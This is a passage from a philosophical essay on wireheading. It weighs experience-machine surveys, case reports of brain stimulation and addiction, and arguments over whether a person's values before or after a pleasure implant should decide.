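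In 2018 Weijers tested the importance of relationships directly, again on Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined being offered a permanent place in a single-person machine, where they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people but nobody real. Weijers asked them to ignore the effects on family, friends, dependents and society, and to say what would be best for themselves. Of 140 people, 42 percent said they should accept.

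Another 101 people read the same story with the addition that all their family, friends and dependents had already accepted places in machines of their own. Participants would never have contact with them again, in reality or in a machine, but could still experience meeting enhanced versions of these people. Sixty-eight percent accepted, and a 26-point difference between groups of this size is very unlikely to be chance.

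The share of participants who stayed out of the machine fell from 58 to 32 percent in the scenario where their family had already gone in, but it is hard to say why. Participants would leave nobody behind who would miss them or need looking after. The real world would also be lonelier, so a hedonist would expect more people to leave it. Participants may also have taken the choice of people they trust as evidence that the machine is a good idea. Weijers concludes from the drop that reality is about half as valuable without existing relationships, but the share of people who choose something doesn't measure how much they value it.

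In both groups, people who described their social relationships as supportive and rewarding were more likely to choose the machine. That makes sense if their families have already gone in, but one would expect the opposite if they haven't. Weijers warns that he tested many personal traits without correcting for the number of tests, so this result may be a fluke.

Putting the results in order of how many people chose the machine or pill shows how much the answers vary:

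| Choice | Study | Chose machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Equally happy life for Boris, real or in a machine | Rowland | 10% |
| Nozick's 1974 machine | Weijers (2014) | 16% |
| Machine, in a short description | Hindriks and Douven (2018) | 29% |
| One-person machine | Weijers (2018) | 42% |
| Stay in the machine or be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Pill | Hindriks and Douven (2018) | 53% |
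| More enjoyable machine life for Boris, who has lived half his life in one | Weijers (2014) | 55% |
| One-person machine, with family and friends already in their own | Weijers (2018) | 68% |
| Stay in the machine or be in prison | De Brigard | 87% |

The groups differ too much for exact comparisons, since some were students in a classroom and others were paid workers online. Still, people's attitudes to the machines evidently vary from case to case. They depend on how pleasant each life is, and probably also on who would be in it.

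### Whether answers about family break the rules

Some people say they would refuse the machine because of others. One of Weijers's students wrote, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others." A philosopher in Löhr's study answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," and another mentioned dependents.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who refuse the machine for someone else's sake may fail to respect the terms of the thought experiment, which concerns only what is good for the person who enters. A mother who stays out for her son's sake may be making a sacrifice, like a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, build this restriction into the argument against hedonism by using a premise about what people choose when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.

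This is the right way to treat the answers in a test of hedonism, but they are still informative when the question is what people want. Someone who writes that she can't ignore her husband and son understands that she is supposed to ignore them but refuses, which is fairly direct evidence that she cares about others. Judith's objection to the implant is of the same kind, and she has no reason to drop it just because it would confound a test of hedonism.

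Some of these answers don't break Nozick's own rules. He said that nobody needs to stay out to serve others, because those others can go in too. He didn't say that they would go in, or that they wouldn't mind being left. "Gf would be sad" is a good point if the girlfriend stays outside. It breaks the rules only in wordings like Weijers's, where people must ignore the effects on family and friends.

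Even people who are clearly told to disregard their families may be unable to do so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to telling jurors to suspend their moral judgement in a case of sexual violence because the attacker was mentally incapable. The jurors may try and fail. Some people who refused the machine without mentioning their families may therefore also have refused because of them, and the surveys cannot show how many.

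We also have reasons not to read too much into people's explanations. Weijers notes that people may not know why they chose as they did, and may invent a reason afterwards. Citing responsibilities sounds better than admitting that the tank is creepy. Even when people sincerely cite responsibilities, we don't know what they would do without them. A man who stays out because his daughter needs him might happily go in once she has grown up.

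In the 2018 test, about two thirds of participants were willing to enter an experience machine if their family and friends had already gone into machines, although they would still lose contact with reality and never meet anyone real again. Their family's departure should have mattered less if contact with reality were the main thing holding people back. Attachment to particular people may therefore explain many of the refusals that philosophers have attributed to a love of truth.

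It is unclear whether this attachment is mostly concern for the family's welfare or a wish for their company. Researchers could test this by describing a family that would stay safe and cheerful in the real world and wouldn't miss the participant. Someone concerned only about the family's welfare could then enter the machine, but someone who wanted to be with them would still have a reason to refuse. Nozick's shared machine would test the opposite case, since participants would keep their family's company but lose contact with the real world.

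### How far a simulated life can stand in for plain bliss

The implant Judith's surgeon is offering would give her intense pleasure but no simulated life, so she would have nothing to attribute the pleasure to. A person in Nozick's machine believes that she has friends and is doing things that matter. In Weijers's versions, she also struggles towards her goals and sometimes feels grief. Some of the people who followed their families into the machine may have done so because they would at least seem to see them again, which the implant wouldn't allow. The surveys therefore probably overestimate how many people would accept permanent bliss.

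De Brigard points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. These worlds differ even more from the surgeon's offer, because real people control many of the characters and a user can log off to have dinner with her children.

The refusals are a better guide, but only some of the reasons behind them apply to the implant. People who refuse the machine to be with their families have the same reason to refuse the implant, but those who refuse because they don't want to be deceived have less reason to, since direct stimulation wouldn't change their beliefs.

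In this respect the pill that Hindriks and Douven offered is more like the implant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the pill to amphetamines or cocaine, because it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, and argues that it is a different thought experiment. People who take the pill stay in the real world but have to accept feelings that don't suit their situation.

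More than half may have accepted the pill because someone on it can presumably still go to work and collect the children from school. For permanent pleasure, Judith would have to part with her son, as she would in the machine, but she wouldn't get the illusion of him in return.

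## Whether concern for others would survive permanent pleasure

Judith would go into the operation loving her son, and the surgeon has made no promise about whether she would still love him afterwards. She might still want to go to him, or she might no longer understand why she ever did. Nobody has observed a person in a permanent, maximal state of pleasure, so nobody knows which is more likely. The closest evidence comes from patients with brain electrodes, people with addictions, and a woman who has hardly ever felt pain or anxiety, but they all differ from Judith in ways that limit what we can infer.

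### Four things that could happen to her values

Suppose again that a nurse tells Judith her son is in hospital, this time a year after the operation. If Judith has kept her values and still acts on them, she asks which ward he is on and starts getting out of bed, still feeling wonderful. If she has kept them but they no longer motivate her, she says she hopes he recovers, and means it, but stays in bed. If she has kept them but falsely believes they are fulfilled, she tells the nurse there must be a mistake, because her son is fine. If she has lost them, she understands the news but is indifferent to it.

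An implant that increased liking without changing wanting would be the most likely to let her keep acting on her values. But she would also need to be able to think. It is hard to call a hospital during an orgasm, and the surgeon is promising pleasure at least that intense all day. The closer the pleasure came to the maximum, the harder it would probably be for her to do anything for anyone, even if she still wanted to.

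The implant could stop her values from motivating her in two ways. It might weaken all her desires, as the loss of dopamine did in the rats, until she lay still. Or it might make her crave the current more than anything else, so that she spent all day using the stimulator.

Simulated experience and induced conviction work by giving people a false belief. Plain pleasure might also leave them with one, since elated people tend to overrate how well things are going.

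Value replacement removes Judith's concern for her son on purpose. Direct stimulation might remove it slowly, if Silverstein is right that people come to want whatever has made them happy. Judith would feel the same pleasure whether or not her son was at her bedside, so pleasure would no longer reinforce her wish to have him there. Her concern might therefore last for some years and then fade. Still, parents go on loving a child who died decades ago and can give them no new pleasure, so this kind of love may not need reinforcement.

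Her son could not tell whether she had lost her concern for him or had merely stopped acting on it, because she would not visit him either way. Switching off the current would help only a little. If she then wept and asked for him, she might have cared all along, or her concern might have gone and come back. A better test would offer her choices that require almost no effort while the current was on. For example, a nurse could ask her to blink if she wanted the more experienced of two doctors to treat her son. If she blinked every time, she would still care to some extent, even if she did nothing else for him. But if she didn't, she might have lost either her concern or the drive even to blink.

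### The woman with the thalamic electrode

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a patient whose behaviour resembles the popular story about the rats. She was 48 and had an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. Soon after the operation, she noticed that the current also gave her erotic sensations.

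Mind Hacks' blog post *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report on the woman's use of her implant. She heightened the pleasure by keeping the current on at 75 percent of the maximum, often adding short bursts at full strength, which aroused her but did not bring her to orgasm. At her worst, she stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and family commitments. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to increase the current, despite several episodes of a racing heart.

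B-19 had pleaded to keep pressing his button, but this woman sometimes begged others to limit her access to hers. She always demanded it back after a short break. If she had lost every value except stimulation, she would have had no reason to ask for limits, so her other values had apparently survived in some form without controlling what she did. But she had enough reasons of her own to want to stop that she may not have been thinking of her family.

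Physical and mental symptoms may also have led her to neglect her family, apart from any pleasure or craving. When Portenoy and colleagues tested her with the current on, the left side of her body became weak and lost sensation, and her verbal abilities deteriorated. Over the last two years of the case history, she had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, at times drank water compulsively, and became almost completely inactive.

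She is only one patient, and she was plainly not in bliss. Her case is good evidence that someone can neglect her family for an electrode while part of her wants to stop. But her anxiety and craving were so strong that we can infer little from it about whether pleasure itself wears away concern for others. Her case is mainly an objection to implants that produce craving, which we have already set aside.

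### Elevated mood in Parkinson's patients

Parkinson's patients with implanted electrodes are more like Judith in one respect, because their current stays on. Surgeons place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement, and a battery in the chest sends continuous rapid pulses to relieve tremor and stiffness. Parts of the nucleus are also involved in emotion, and a major reward pathway runs nearby. If the current spreads too far, the patient's mood can change within minutes.

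*Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson’s Disease* reviews the charts of 82 patients whom a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, evaluated between 2015 and 2019. Nine (11 percent) developed an elevated mood because of the stimulation. The review describes five cases, all men, whose episodes lasted from minutes to months. In four of the five, the symptoms returned whenever doctors used the same electrode contacts, which is strong evidence that the current caused them.

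One 73-year-old, usually calm and quiet, became agitated and very talkative about fifteen minutes after his doctors raised the voltage on one contact from 2.7 to 3.5 volts. He recovered after they lowered it. When they tried the higher setting again two weeks later, he felt euphoric, paced the office, grabbed a female examiner's leg, and waved his arms as if conducting an orchestra. Another man became irritable, not happy. When his computer malfunctioned, he punched the screen and broke it.

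The relatives of a third man, also 73, told the doctors that he had become "hyper". He slept less, talked fast, and spent ten to twelve hours a day reading about Parkinson's disease online because he believed he was going to solve it. He was still interested in the world, and a cure would have helped millions of other people as well as himself, but his high mood had made him overestimate what he could achieve. An elated Judith might likewise persuade herself that her son was doing very well. She might also become more active, since these patients tended to pursue their goals harder.

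The review mentions a lack of empathy in one patient two days after his operation. The stimulation cannot have caused it, because his doctors did not switch it on until three weeks later. The review attributes his early symptoms mostly to a heavy load of Parkinson's medication in a man with a family history of bipolar disorder, perhaps together with the effect of the surgery itself.

We can't take 11 percent as the rate among all patients with such electrodes, because doctors mainly referred those with severe behavioural symptoms to the psychiatrist. In earlier reports, the rate of mania or milder elation was 4 to 15 percent. Four of the five men described had a psychiatric history or other risk factors, which Judith may not have.

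Relatives can notice changes that patients miss. For *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham and colleagues tested 40 patients before the operation and three months after it. According to *Becoming more oneself?*, an article on stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, the patients had become more impulsive and scored lower on persistence and on "self-transcendence", which roughly means they were more self-centred. Close relatives also saw them acting with less thought for the consequences, but the patients rated themselves unchanged on this point.

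So if the surgeon asked Judith after a year whether she still cared about her son, her yes would not be enough evidence. He would also need to ask the relatives raising the boy. They would have biases too, because they know about the operation, may be exhausted, and may blame the device for changes caused by the disease.

*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025) reports a survey of 17 Parkinson's patients with stimulators and a close relative of each. Fourteen of the relatives reported an increase in the patient's neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood, and 13 reported that the patient had become less outgoing. The relatives were relying on memory, typically four years after treatment began. Parkinson's disease gets worse over four years with or without a stimulator, so the treatment may not have caused these changes.

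The operation does not reliably make life harder for families, either. Mosley, Breakspear and colleagues followed 64 patients and their caregivers from before the operation and found that stimulation did not change the burden on caregivers (*Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms*, 2018). *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises an Australian study of 11 patients and their caregivers, in which personality changes affected the caregivers directly. But the treatment also returned some patients to who they had been before the illness.

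Different stimulation settings can affect the same person's relationships in opposite ways. One patient felt his long-standing depression lift as soon as he woke from the operation, and his family welcomed the change. He enjoyed giving his grandchildren presents and seeing them smile, although his wife thought he sometimes overdid it. His improved mood was evidently compatible with affection for them. Nine months after surgery, his doctors activated a second contact on one electrode to treat his remaining symptoms. He became manic, gambled, drove dangerously and threatened his family.

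None of this research measures how much the patients wanted good things for other people, or what they would have given up to bring those things about, which is what Judith most needs to know. An irritable man who shouts at his wife may still love her. But the findings do count against the predictions that raised mood always makes people kinder and that continuous stimulation always makes them indifferent to their families.

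### Parents with addictions

Addiction is much more common than either kind of electrode, and it often harms the people Judith worries about. Some addicted parents leave their children unfed or alone, or spend the rent on drugs. Anyone watching might conclude that these parents have stopped loving their children.

Many addicted parents say they still care about their children, and some of their behaviour supports this. They hide their drug use from the children, feel ashamed, and promise to stop for the children's sake, but then they relapse. Sensitization, as Robinson and Berridge describe it, would explain how a parent can be sincere and still fail. A father can believe that his daughter's school trip matters more than heroin and still spend the trip money on heroin.

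Some parents recover from drug addiction, get their children back from relatives or foster care, and bring them up well. It is more plausible that craving had overpowered their concern for their children than that drugs had erased it, since they would then have had to acquire it again from nothing. This is especially plausible when a parent went into treatment to get the children back.

However, recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. Parents who recover may be those whose concern lasted best, and others never come back for their children. A parent might also lose the concern and rebuild it through months of supervised visits, out of duty at first. Drugs also wear off, so an addicted mother has mornings when she is sober, miserable and able to think about her son. Those mornings may keep her concern alive, but Judith wouldn't have them because her pleasure would never stop.

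Addiction is also a better model of craving than of pleasure. The surgeon's implant need not cause craving, since Judith will never have to do anything to get the next dose. So the harm addicts do to their families is a strong warning about implants that act on wanting, but much weaker evidence about one that acts on liking.

### A woman who hardly ever feels bad

Evidence could come from people who have felt unusually good for a very long time without being ill or addicted. Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in the Scottish Highlands, is the best-known candidate. She first came to doctors' attention at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that usually causes a lot of pain. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) report in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* that she had had cuts and burns without pain all her life, and often noticed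 a burn only when she smelled it.

She scores zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She told the researchers that she never panics and that she stayed calm in a recent car accident, and they describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic. They trace her condition to two genetic variants that she inherited together. One is common, and the other is a small deletion near the gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 percent more of it than the blood of four people tested for comparison.

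Habib and colleagues did not test how much Cameron cares about others, so we depend on journalism for that. In *A world without pain*, Ariel Levy's profile for the *New Yorker*, Cameron says she knows that people are in pain because she can see it, but that for her it is "an abstract thing". She has been married for 25 years and has never had a fight with her husband. In another passage, quoted in NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering*, she recalls that she could always tell when people were upset or hurt, and didn't think they were silly for crying. When something bad happens, she immediately looks for a way to make it better but doesn't dwell on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of a group that hopes to learn from her case adds that she cries at sad films like anyone else.

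If these accounts are accurate, a person can live seventy years with almost no dread or grief and still notice other people's troubles and try to help. This counts against the view that people have to suffer a good deal themselves to care about suffering. Such a person might be more useful in a crisis than a parent who panics.

But Cameron is only one person, and the main witnesses are she and people who like her. She is also much less like Judith after the operation than she seems. A zero on a depression questionnaire means no symptoms of depression, and plenty of ordinary people score zero in a good week. Cameron lacks most of the lows, but there is no evidence that she feels anything near the greatest pleasure a brain can produce. Her moods also still change with events, as her reactions to sad films show. Her case is at most evidence that concern can survive without much distress, and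 it tells us nothing about concern in someone whose feelings never change.

### Good moods and helping

Psychologists have also tested whether briefly raising people's moods makes them more helpful. In a 1972 experiment, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. As each caller came out, a woman walking past dropped a folder full of papers. Fourteen of the 16 callers who had found a dime helped her pick the papers up, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't.

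A dime is unlikely to have such an enormous effect. Blevins and Murphy repeated the telephone experiment in 1974, as did Weyant and Clark in 1977, and neither pair found that the coin made people more helpful. But in 1988 Carlson, Charlin and Miller combined the results of many studies that cheered people up in different ways, and found that good moods did increase helping on average. Researchers at the time often left failed experiments unpublished, so the true effect is probably smaller than the published average.

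Even a reliable effect would be hard to extend to Judith. The experiments lasted minutes, the pleasures were tiny, and helping usually required no sacrifice. Isen and Stanley Simmonds also found that people who had come across a dime were less willing to help with a task they expected to spoil their mood. This suggests that cheerful people help partly to stay cheerful. Judith would have no such reason to help or to refuse, because her mood would stay the same whether she sat with a frightened child or ignored him. If she still helped, it would have to be because she wanted to help him.

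### Raising the baseline and keeping the ups and downs

The philosopher David Pearce wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, but he doesn't want everyone to live like Judith after her operation. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, he blames the image of the lever-pressing rat for badly misleading people about the options. He would use genetic engineering to raise the set-point, the level around which a person's mood fluctuates, until even a bad day felt better than a good day does now. Mood would still go up and down, along what he calls gradients of well-being.

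Pearce argues that natural selection tied pleasure and pain to what animals perceived and what they could do about it, because feelings unrelated to their surroundings would have given them no advantage. A mother feels bad when her child cries and better once she has comforted him, and the difference helps guide her. He thinks this guidance depends on the difference, so people could still have it without ever feeling worse than neutral.

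His proposal can be written as a formula, in which each mood someone would have had is multiplied by one number and raised by another:

new mood = a × old mood + b

Pearce gives no figures, but suppose that zero is neutral and that Judith's mood is now +4 when her son comes home well and −6 when he is in hospital. She could then have any of these lives:

| Change to Judith's mood | a | b | Son comes home well | Son in hospital | Difference |
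|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 4 | −6 | 10 |
| Higher baseline, same swings | 1 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Higher baseline, smaller swings | 0.2 | 12 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 2 |
| Uniform bliss | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A creature that chose only by comparing expected moods would make the same choices in the first three lives, because the option with the best expected mood stays the best as long as a is greater than zero. With uniform bliss, a is zero and every option has the same expected mood, so expected mood gives the creature no reason to choose one over another.

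Judith doesn't choose only by her expected mood, so she might still try to help her son under uniform bliss. But she would lack the feelings that now alert her to a problem and keep her attention on it until she has dealt with it. If only her baseline mood were raised, she would keep those feelings, provided her mood still rose and fell enough. If the swings became too small, she may not notice them among the ordinary fluctuations of a day, and she may act on other impulses instead.

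With the higher baseline and the same swings, Judith's mood in the hospital corridor would be +4, as good as it is now when her son comes home well. She would be much less happy than usual and would go to find a doctor, but she wouldn't be sad. Many parents would say that someone who felt that good beside a very sick child did not really love him. Pearce could answer that the boy needs a doctor and a calm mother, and that her misery would do nothing for him. That answer is persuasive about treatment, but less so about company, because people who are frightened or grieving often want someone to be sad with them, and a cheerful helper can make them feel more alone.

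Cameron's tears at sad films suggest that a person can lose most of her suffering and keep some concern for others. But nobody knows whether that concern would last at the much higher levels of happiness Pearce has in mind. His other reasons for expecting happy people to be kind are mostly hopes. He suggests that safer versions of MDMA, a drug that can make people feel close to one another, might sustain love and empathy. He also thinks that once parents can choose their children's genes, they may favour genes for unselfishness, so that kindness spreads. They may, but some parents would surely prefer a child who outcompetes others. Pearce admits that people might simply become "happier egotists", and that botched engineering might make life worse.

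His proposal would at least let Judith go home, bring up her son and keep working on the pipes while feeling better than anyone does now. But she would have to give up some of what the surgeon offered, because her pleasure can't respond to how her son is doing unless it is sometimes below its maximum.

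## Whether the values held before or after should decide

Suppose Judith takes the full implant after all, and it wears away her concern for her son. She would have refused the operation if she had known this beforehand. A year later a relative asks whether she wants the current switched off, and she says no, it is the best thing that ever happened to her. She is sincere both times, and she may know all the facts both times, so more information won't settle the matter. In the reversed experience machine, people often stayed with the life they already had, but the machine hadn't altered their values, whereas the implant has altered Judith's.

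### Gandhi and the pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a story about Gandhi to explain why a rational person would judge such a change by what she wants now. *preference stability*, an entry on LessWrong, describes someone offering Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi realizes that he would probably act on that desire if he took the pill. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone killed now, even though he might be delighted with his new life afterward.

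Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, draws from this the general rule that, under ordinary circumstances, rational agents change themselves only in ways that preserve their preferences about how things turn out. Omohundro (2008) predicts much the same of advanced AI systems, with some exceptions. By this rule, Judith's loss of concern for her son counts against the implant, because a mother who no longer cares about her son is less likely to do anything for him.

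But the story only explains what each person will choose, and the same reasoning works for anyone. A contented murderer could use it to refuse a pill that would make him gentle. After a year of bliss, Judith could use it to refuse to have the current switched off. So we need some further reason to side with Judith as she was when she signed the consent form.

The phrase "ordinary circumstances" also matters, because people might accept a change to their values in unusual ones. A LessWrong user called erratio imagines a pill that makes murder seem acceptable to Gandhi and leaves his other values alone, and asks whether he should take it if a serial killer is hiding under his bed, or if he is the only person who can kill a researcher who is about to complete a dangerous AI. If Gandhi mainly wants fewer people to die, he might take it in the second case. If he mainly wants never to kill anyone,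 he won't. Judith might likewise accept the implant if the surgeon promised to replace every lead pipe in the country in return. This is consistent with the argument, which is only that she will judge a change to her values by its effect on the things she cares about now.

Yampolskiy doubts that any of this carries over to real people. Gandhi knows exactly what his pill does, but someone who finds a pill in real life doesn't, and predicting its effects perfectly is almost impossible. Judith faces the same problem, since nobody knows whether permanent pleasure would leave her concern intact. That uncertainty makes her decision harder, but it is hardly a reason to get the implant, because she might stop caring about her son.

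He also objects that people have no explicit utility function and choose their goals arbitrarily. He thinks wireheading is as valid as any other activity for someone without a real goal. People also differ in their degree of commitment. He calls those who would not give up their cause for anything "wirehead proof", but thinks people who drift from one activity to another would trade any goal for a large enough reward.

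He is surely right that commitment varies, and a half-hearted campaigner would have less reason to refuse than Judith does. But "arbitrarily" is too strong, because Judith didn't pick her son's welfare from a list of possible goals. Even if she had come to care about lead pipes by accident, because a friend took her to a meeting, children would still be drinking water from those pipes.

Yampolskiy supports his view by claiming that more intelligent people experiment more with drugs, that people take fewer drugs once they have a child to look after, and that fame or the death of a child makes drug use more likely. He cites a study for the first claim but nothing for the other two, so I would not rely on those two. The patterns they describe also have simpler explanations. A new parent may give up drugs for lack of time and money, and a bereaved parent may drink because she is in pain, even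 if she still has goals.

### Whether Judith could be wrong about what she wants

Some defenders of wireheading say that on the morning of the operation, Judith is mistaken in thinking she doesn't want permanent pleasure. She would want it once she had it, they argue, so she must have wanted it all along. Kaj Sotala admits in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* that he once used this argument. He now thinks it confuses learning what you want with being changed so that you want something else. If a woman wants the implant only after getting it, the implant has altered her brain, and her new desire doesn't show that she was mistaken before.

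A commenter on the post objects with the example of a man who refuses to try sushi until a friend talks him into it, and afterwards eats it all the time. Most people would say that he had been wrong about sushi. Another commenter points out that the man wrongly expected the sushi to taste horrible, whereas Judith rightly expects the implant to feel wonderful, so her refusal doesn't rest on a false prediction. Sotala accepts that people can be mistaken about what they will like, as the man was about sushi.

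Another participant, Wei Dai, gives the example of choosing between a red ice cream and a blue one. You know nothing about how they taste, so you choose the red one because you like red. A very reliable AI then tells you that if you knew the tastes, you would choose the blue. Surely you would switch. Sotala agrees that he would, because he wanted the nicer ice cream all along and has just found out which one it is. But if he wanted the nicest ice cream that isn't blue, the news would make no difference to him. Judith is in this second position if she wants the happiest life she can have while bringing up her son.

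Wei Dai points out that knowing bliss is "the best" feeling doesn't tell anyone how good it is, so Judith may be badly underrating it. She could try the implant for a week, but Sotala doubts that she would still know how good it was afterward. Remembering bliss doesn't recreate it, and the memory might make her long for more or have little effect on her. If she did long for more, it would be very hard to tell whether she had learned something about pleasure or had developed a craving.

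So Sotala is right about this case, because Judith has no obvious false beliefs about the implant, but his title claims too much. People are mistaken about what they want whenever they have false beliefs about it, as when a woman wants to marry a man because she wrongly thinks he is kind.

### Letting present wants decide

Perhaps, then, what a person wants now should decide. Jeff Kaufman considers this in a blog post, *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012). He imagines a future in which most people work hard for fifteen years, save up, and start wireheading at thirty, but a few refuse. If only happiness matters, it seems the government should put wires in their brains by force, since their distress would be tiny next to a lifetime of euphoria. Kaufman finds this repellent, and wonders whether he should try to satisfy people's preferences instead of making them happy.

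He specifies in a note that these have to be their current preferences. If future ones counted too, the government could wire up a man who hated the idea and then justify it by his even stronger wish to stay wired up.

In one of Kaufman's two counterexamples, a small child sitting in front of a fire points at a glowing coal and shouts that she wants it. Nobody should give it to her. I don't think this is much of a problem for the rule, because the child doesn't know that the coal will burn her, and she already wants not to be in pain. If the rule counts only well-informed wants, it doesn't imply that anyone should give her the coal.

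In Kaufman's other, harder example, he explains what alcohol does to a fetus in a society where pregnant women drink heavily, and people reply that the baby doesn't care. They are right that an early fetus has no wants, informed or otherwise. But the drinking will harm a child who will later care a great deal, so later wants must count for something. Kaufman remains undecided. He thinks joy and suffering match his intuitions better than preferences do, but neither matches all of them.

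The rule also gives the opposite result after the operation. A year later, Judith wants to stay in bliss, so under the rule the current should stay on. That may be acceptable if she chose the implant. One commenter on Sotala's post holds that only informed consent beforehand can make rewiring a brain acceptable, and that nobody has the right to drag a person back out of a state she chose. But if somebody had forced the implant on her, the rule would still protect the result of that assault once the operation was finished.

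Judith could guard against some of this by writing on the consent form that the surgeon must turn the implant off if she ever stops caring about her son. But the surgeon would then have to overrule a delighted woman because of a form she had signed earlier, and many doctors would find that very hard.

### Counting both sets of wants

If neither set of wants can be ignored, one might try to combine them. A commenter on Sotala's post proposes judging each option by both utility functions and going by the more pessimistic result. This sounds suitably cautious, but another commenter points out a technical flaw. A utility function only represents an order of preference, together with how large the gaps between options are relative to one another. You can multiply every score by a positive number and add a constant, and it still describes exactly the same preferences:

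U′ = aU + b, where a is greater than zero

Suppose we give Judith's two sets of wants these scores:

| | Refuse the implant | Accept the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Wants before | 8 | 2 |
| Wants after | 3 | 9 |
| Lower of the two | 3 | 2 |

The cautious rule picks the option with the higher figure in the bottom row, so Judith refuses. If we divide her later scores by ten, her later self still prefers the implant just as strongly, but the lower figures become 0.3 for refusing and 0.9 for accepting, so under the rule she accepts. The answer therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units. To avoid this, we would need some way to compare the strength of her wants before and after, such as how much pain she would accept to get her way each time.

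Even with a common scale, adding wants together gives strange results, as Derek Parfit shows in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unmet for an hour, and he will give you all the drug you need. The injections give no pleasure, and the rest of your life will stay as it is now.

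Parfit gives no figures, but suppose that your desire not to be an addict has a strength of 1,000 and each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 10. Forty years contain about 14,600 mornings, so the drug fulfils desires with a combined strength of 146,000 and frustrates one with a strength of 1,000. A theory that adds up fulfilled desires therefore implies that Parfit has greatly benefited you, though almost nobody would thank him for it.

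His solution is to separate preferences about a particular moment from preferences about your life as a whole, or a large part of it. He calls the second kind global. The craving at seven in the morning is a preference about the moment. If you compare a life with the drug and a life without it, you prefer the one without, so under a theory that counts only global preferences, the drug has made your life worse.

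That seems right about the drug. It also fits the woman with the thalamic electrode, who wanted the current from minute to minute but begged other people to limit her access to it. But Parfit's addict regrets the addiction for the rest of his life, so his global preference stays the same, while Judith's might change. Before the operation she prefers a life with her son in it, and afterwards she may look back over her whole life and prefer the bliss. Counting only global preferences would then not settle whether her earlier or later one should decide.

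### Replacing one set of wants with another

If all that matters is how well a person's wants are met, there is no objection to replacing them with wants that are easier to meet. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that would do this to him. He is devoted to his spouse, friends and family, to philosophy and to mountain biking. After taking the pill, he would care about none of them and want only things like casual sex, television and mindless work. He would get plenty of all three, and his life would have more satisfaction overall.

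Michael St. Jules, writing for other effective altruists, makes Arneson's pill example harder to dismiss. In his version, the pill replaces Arneson's values without surgery, leaving him wanting only to know more about the world. He leaves Sam and spends his days happily reading science. He has no false beliefs and is better off by every subjective measure, including satisfaction with his life as a whole, so appealing to Parfit's global preferences can't show that the pill harmed him.

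John Rawls complained that such theories turn people into "bare persons", who would drop any loyalty or attachment if a different one promised them more well-being. St. Jules accepts that Arneson should take the pill if he cares more about his own satisfaction than about Sam. But if Arneson would rather keep Sam, St. Jules thinks the pill would be worse for him, however satisfied it left him.

He reasons that taking the pill would frustrate wants Arneson already has, whereas refusing it would deprive nobody, because the wants it would have created would never exist. St. Jules compares this to the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". By analogy, we have reason to fulfil the wants people have, but no reason to create new wants in order to fulfil them.

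This is the reason missing from the Gandhi story. Judith's wish for her son to do well exists whatever she decides. Her later delight with the implant will exist only if she accepts it, so she isn't ignoring anyone if she leaves that delight out of her decision on the morning of the operation. The view also explains Kaufman's example of the fetus. The child will want a healthy body whether or not the mother drinks, so that desire already counts.

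The pill can frustrate a person's old wants even though it also removes them, so that nobody is left afterwards to mind. Similarly, if a parent saves for her children and a thief empties the account after her death, he frustrates what she wanted even though she isn't there to mind.

A harder objection concerns which wants exist "anyway". Suppose Arneson is about to swallow the pill because he mistakes it for a sweet. If we do nothing, he will have the wants the pill gives him, so if those are the wants that count, we should let him swallow it. That conclusion is absurd, and St. Jules can avoid it only by leaving out wants that the pill itself would create, even when nobody plans to give it to him.

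Other philosophers prefer a compromise in which new wants count for something, but the gain has to be large to justify replacing the old ones. This fits the ordinary judgement that it can be good for a child to acquire an interest she would never have had otherwise, or for a man to get over his first love. St. Jules answers that a child who takes to the violin usually had the capacity to enjoy it already. That is true of many children, but probably not of everything that people learn to love. The compromise offers Judith little protection anyway, because if any gain is large enough to justify replacing her old wants, a lifetime of the greatest possible pleasure must be.

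One could also say that lives with such different wants can't be compared at all. Arneson says we should then be neither glad nor sad for a friend's sake if he took the pill by accident. But we would also have no reason based on his own good to stop a stranger from slipping it into his coffee.

Sometimes, however, it makes sense to change what one wants. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* discusses Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the last tests if she took them. She could instead take a pill that would make her content as a pilot. Becoming an astronaut seems the better choice, and Dale Dorsey, who invented the case, thinks Faith owes it to herself to take the tests. Yet she would have equal reason to take the pill if all that mattered were how well her wants matched her life. But if she had failed the medical and could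 never go into space, the pill might be a kindness, since it would end a disappointment that nothing else could.

Judith is more like Faith before the medical, because her son is nine and she can still do a great deal for him.

### Why becoming a parent seems different

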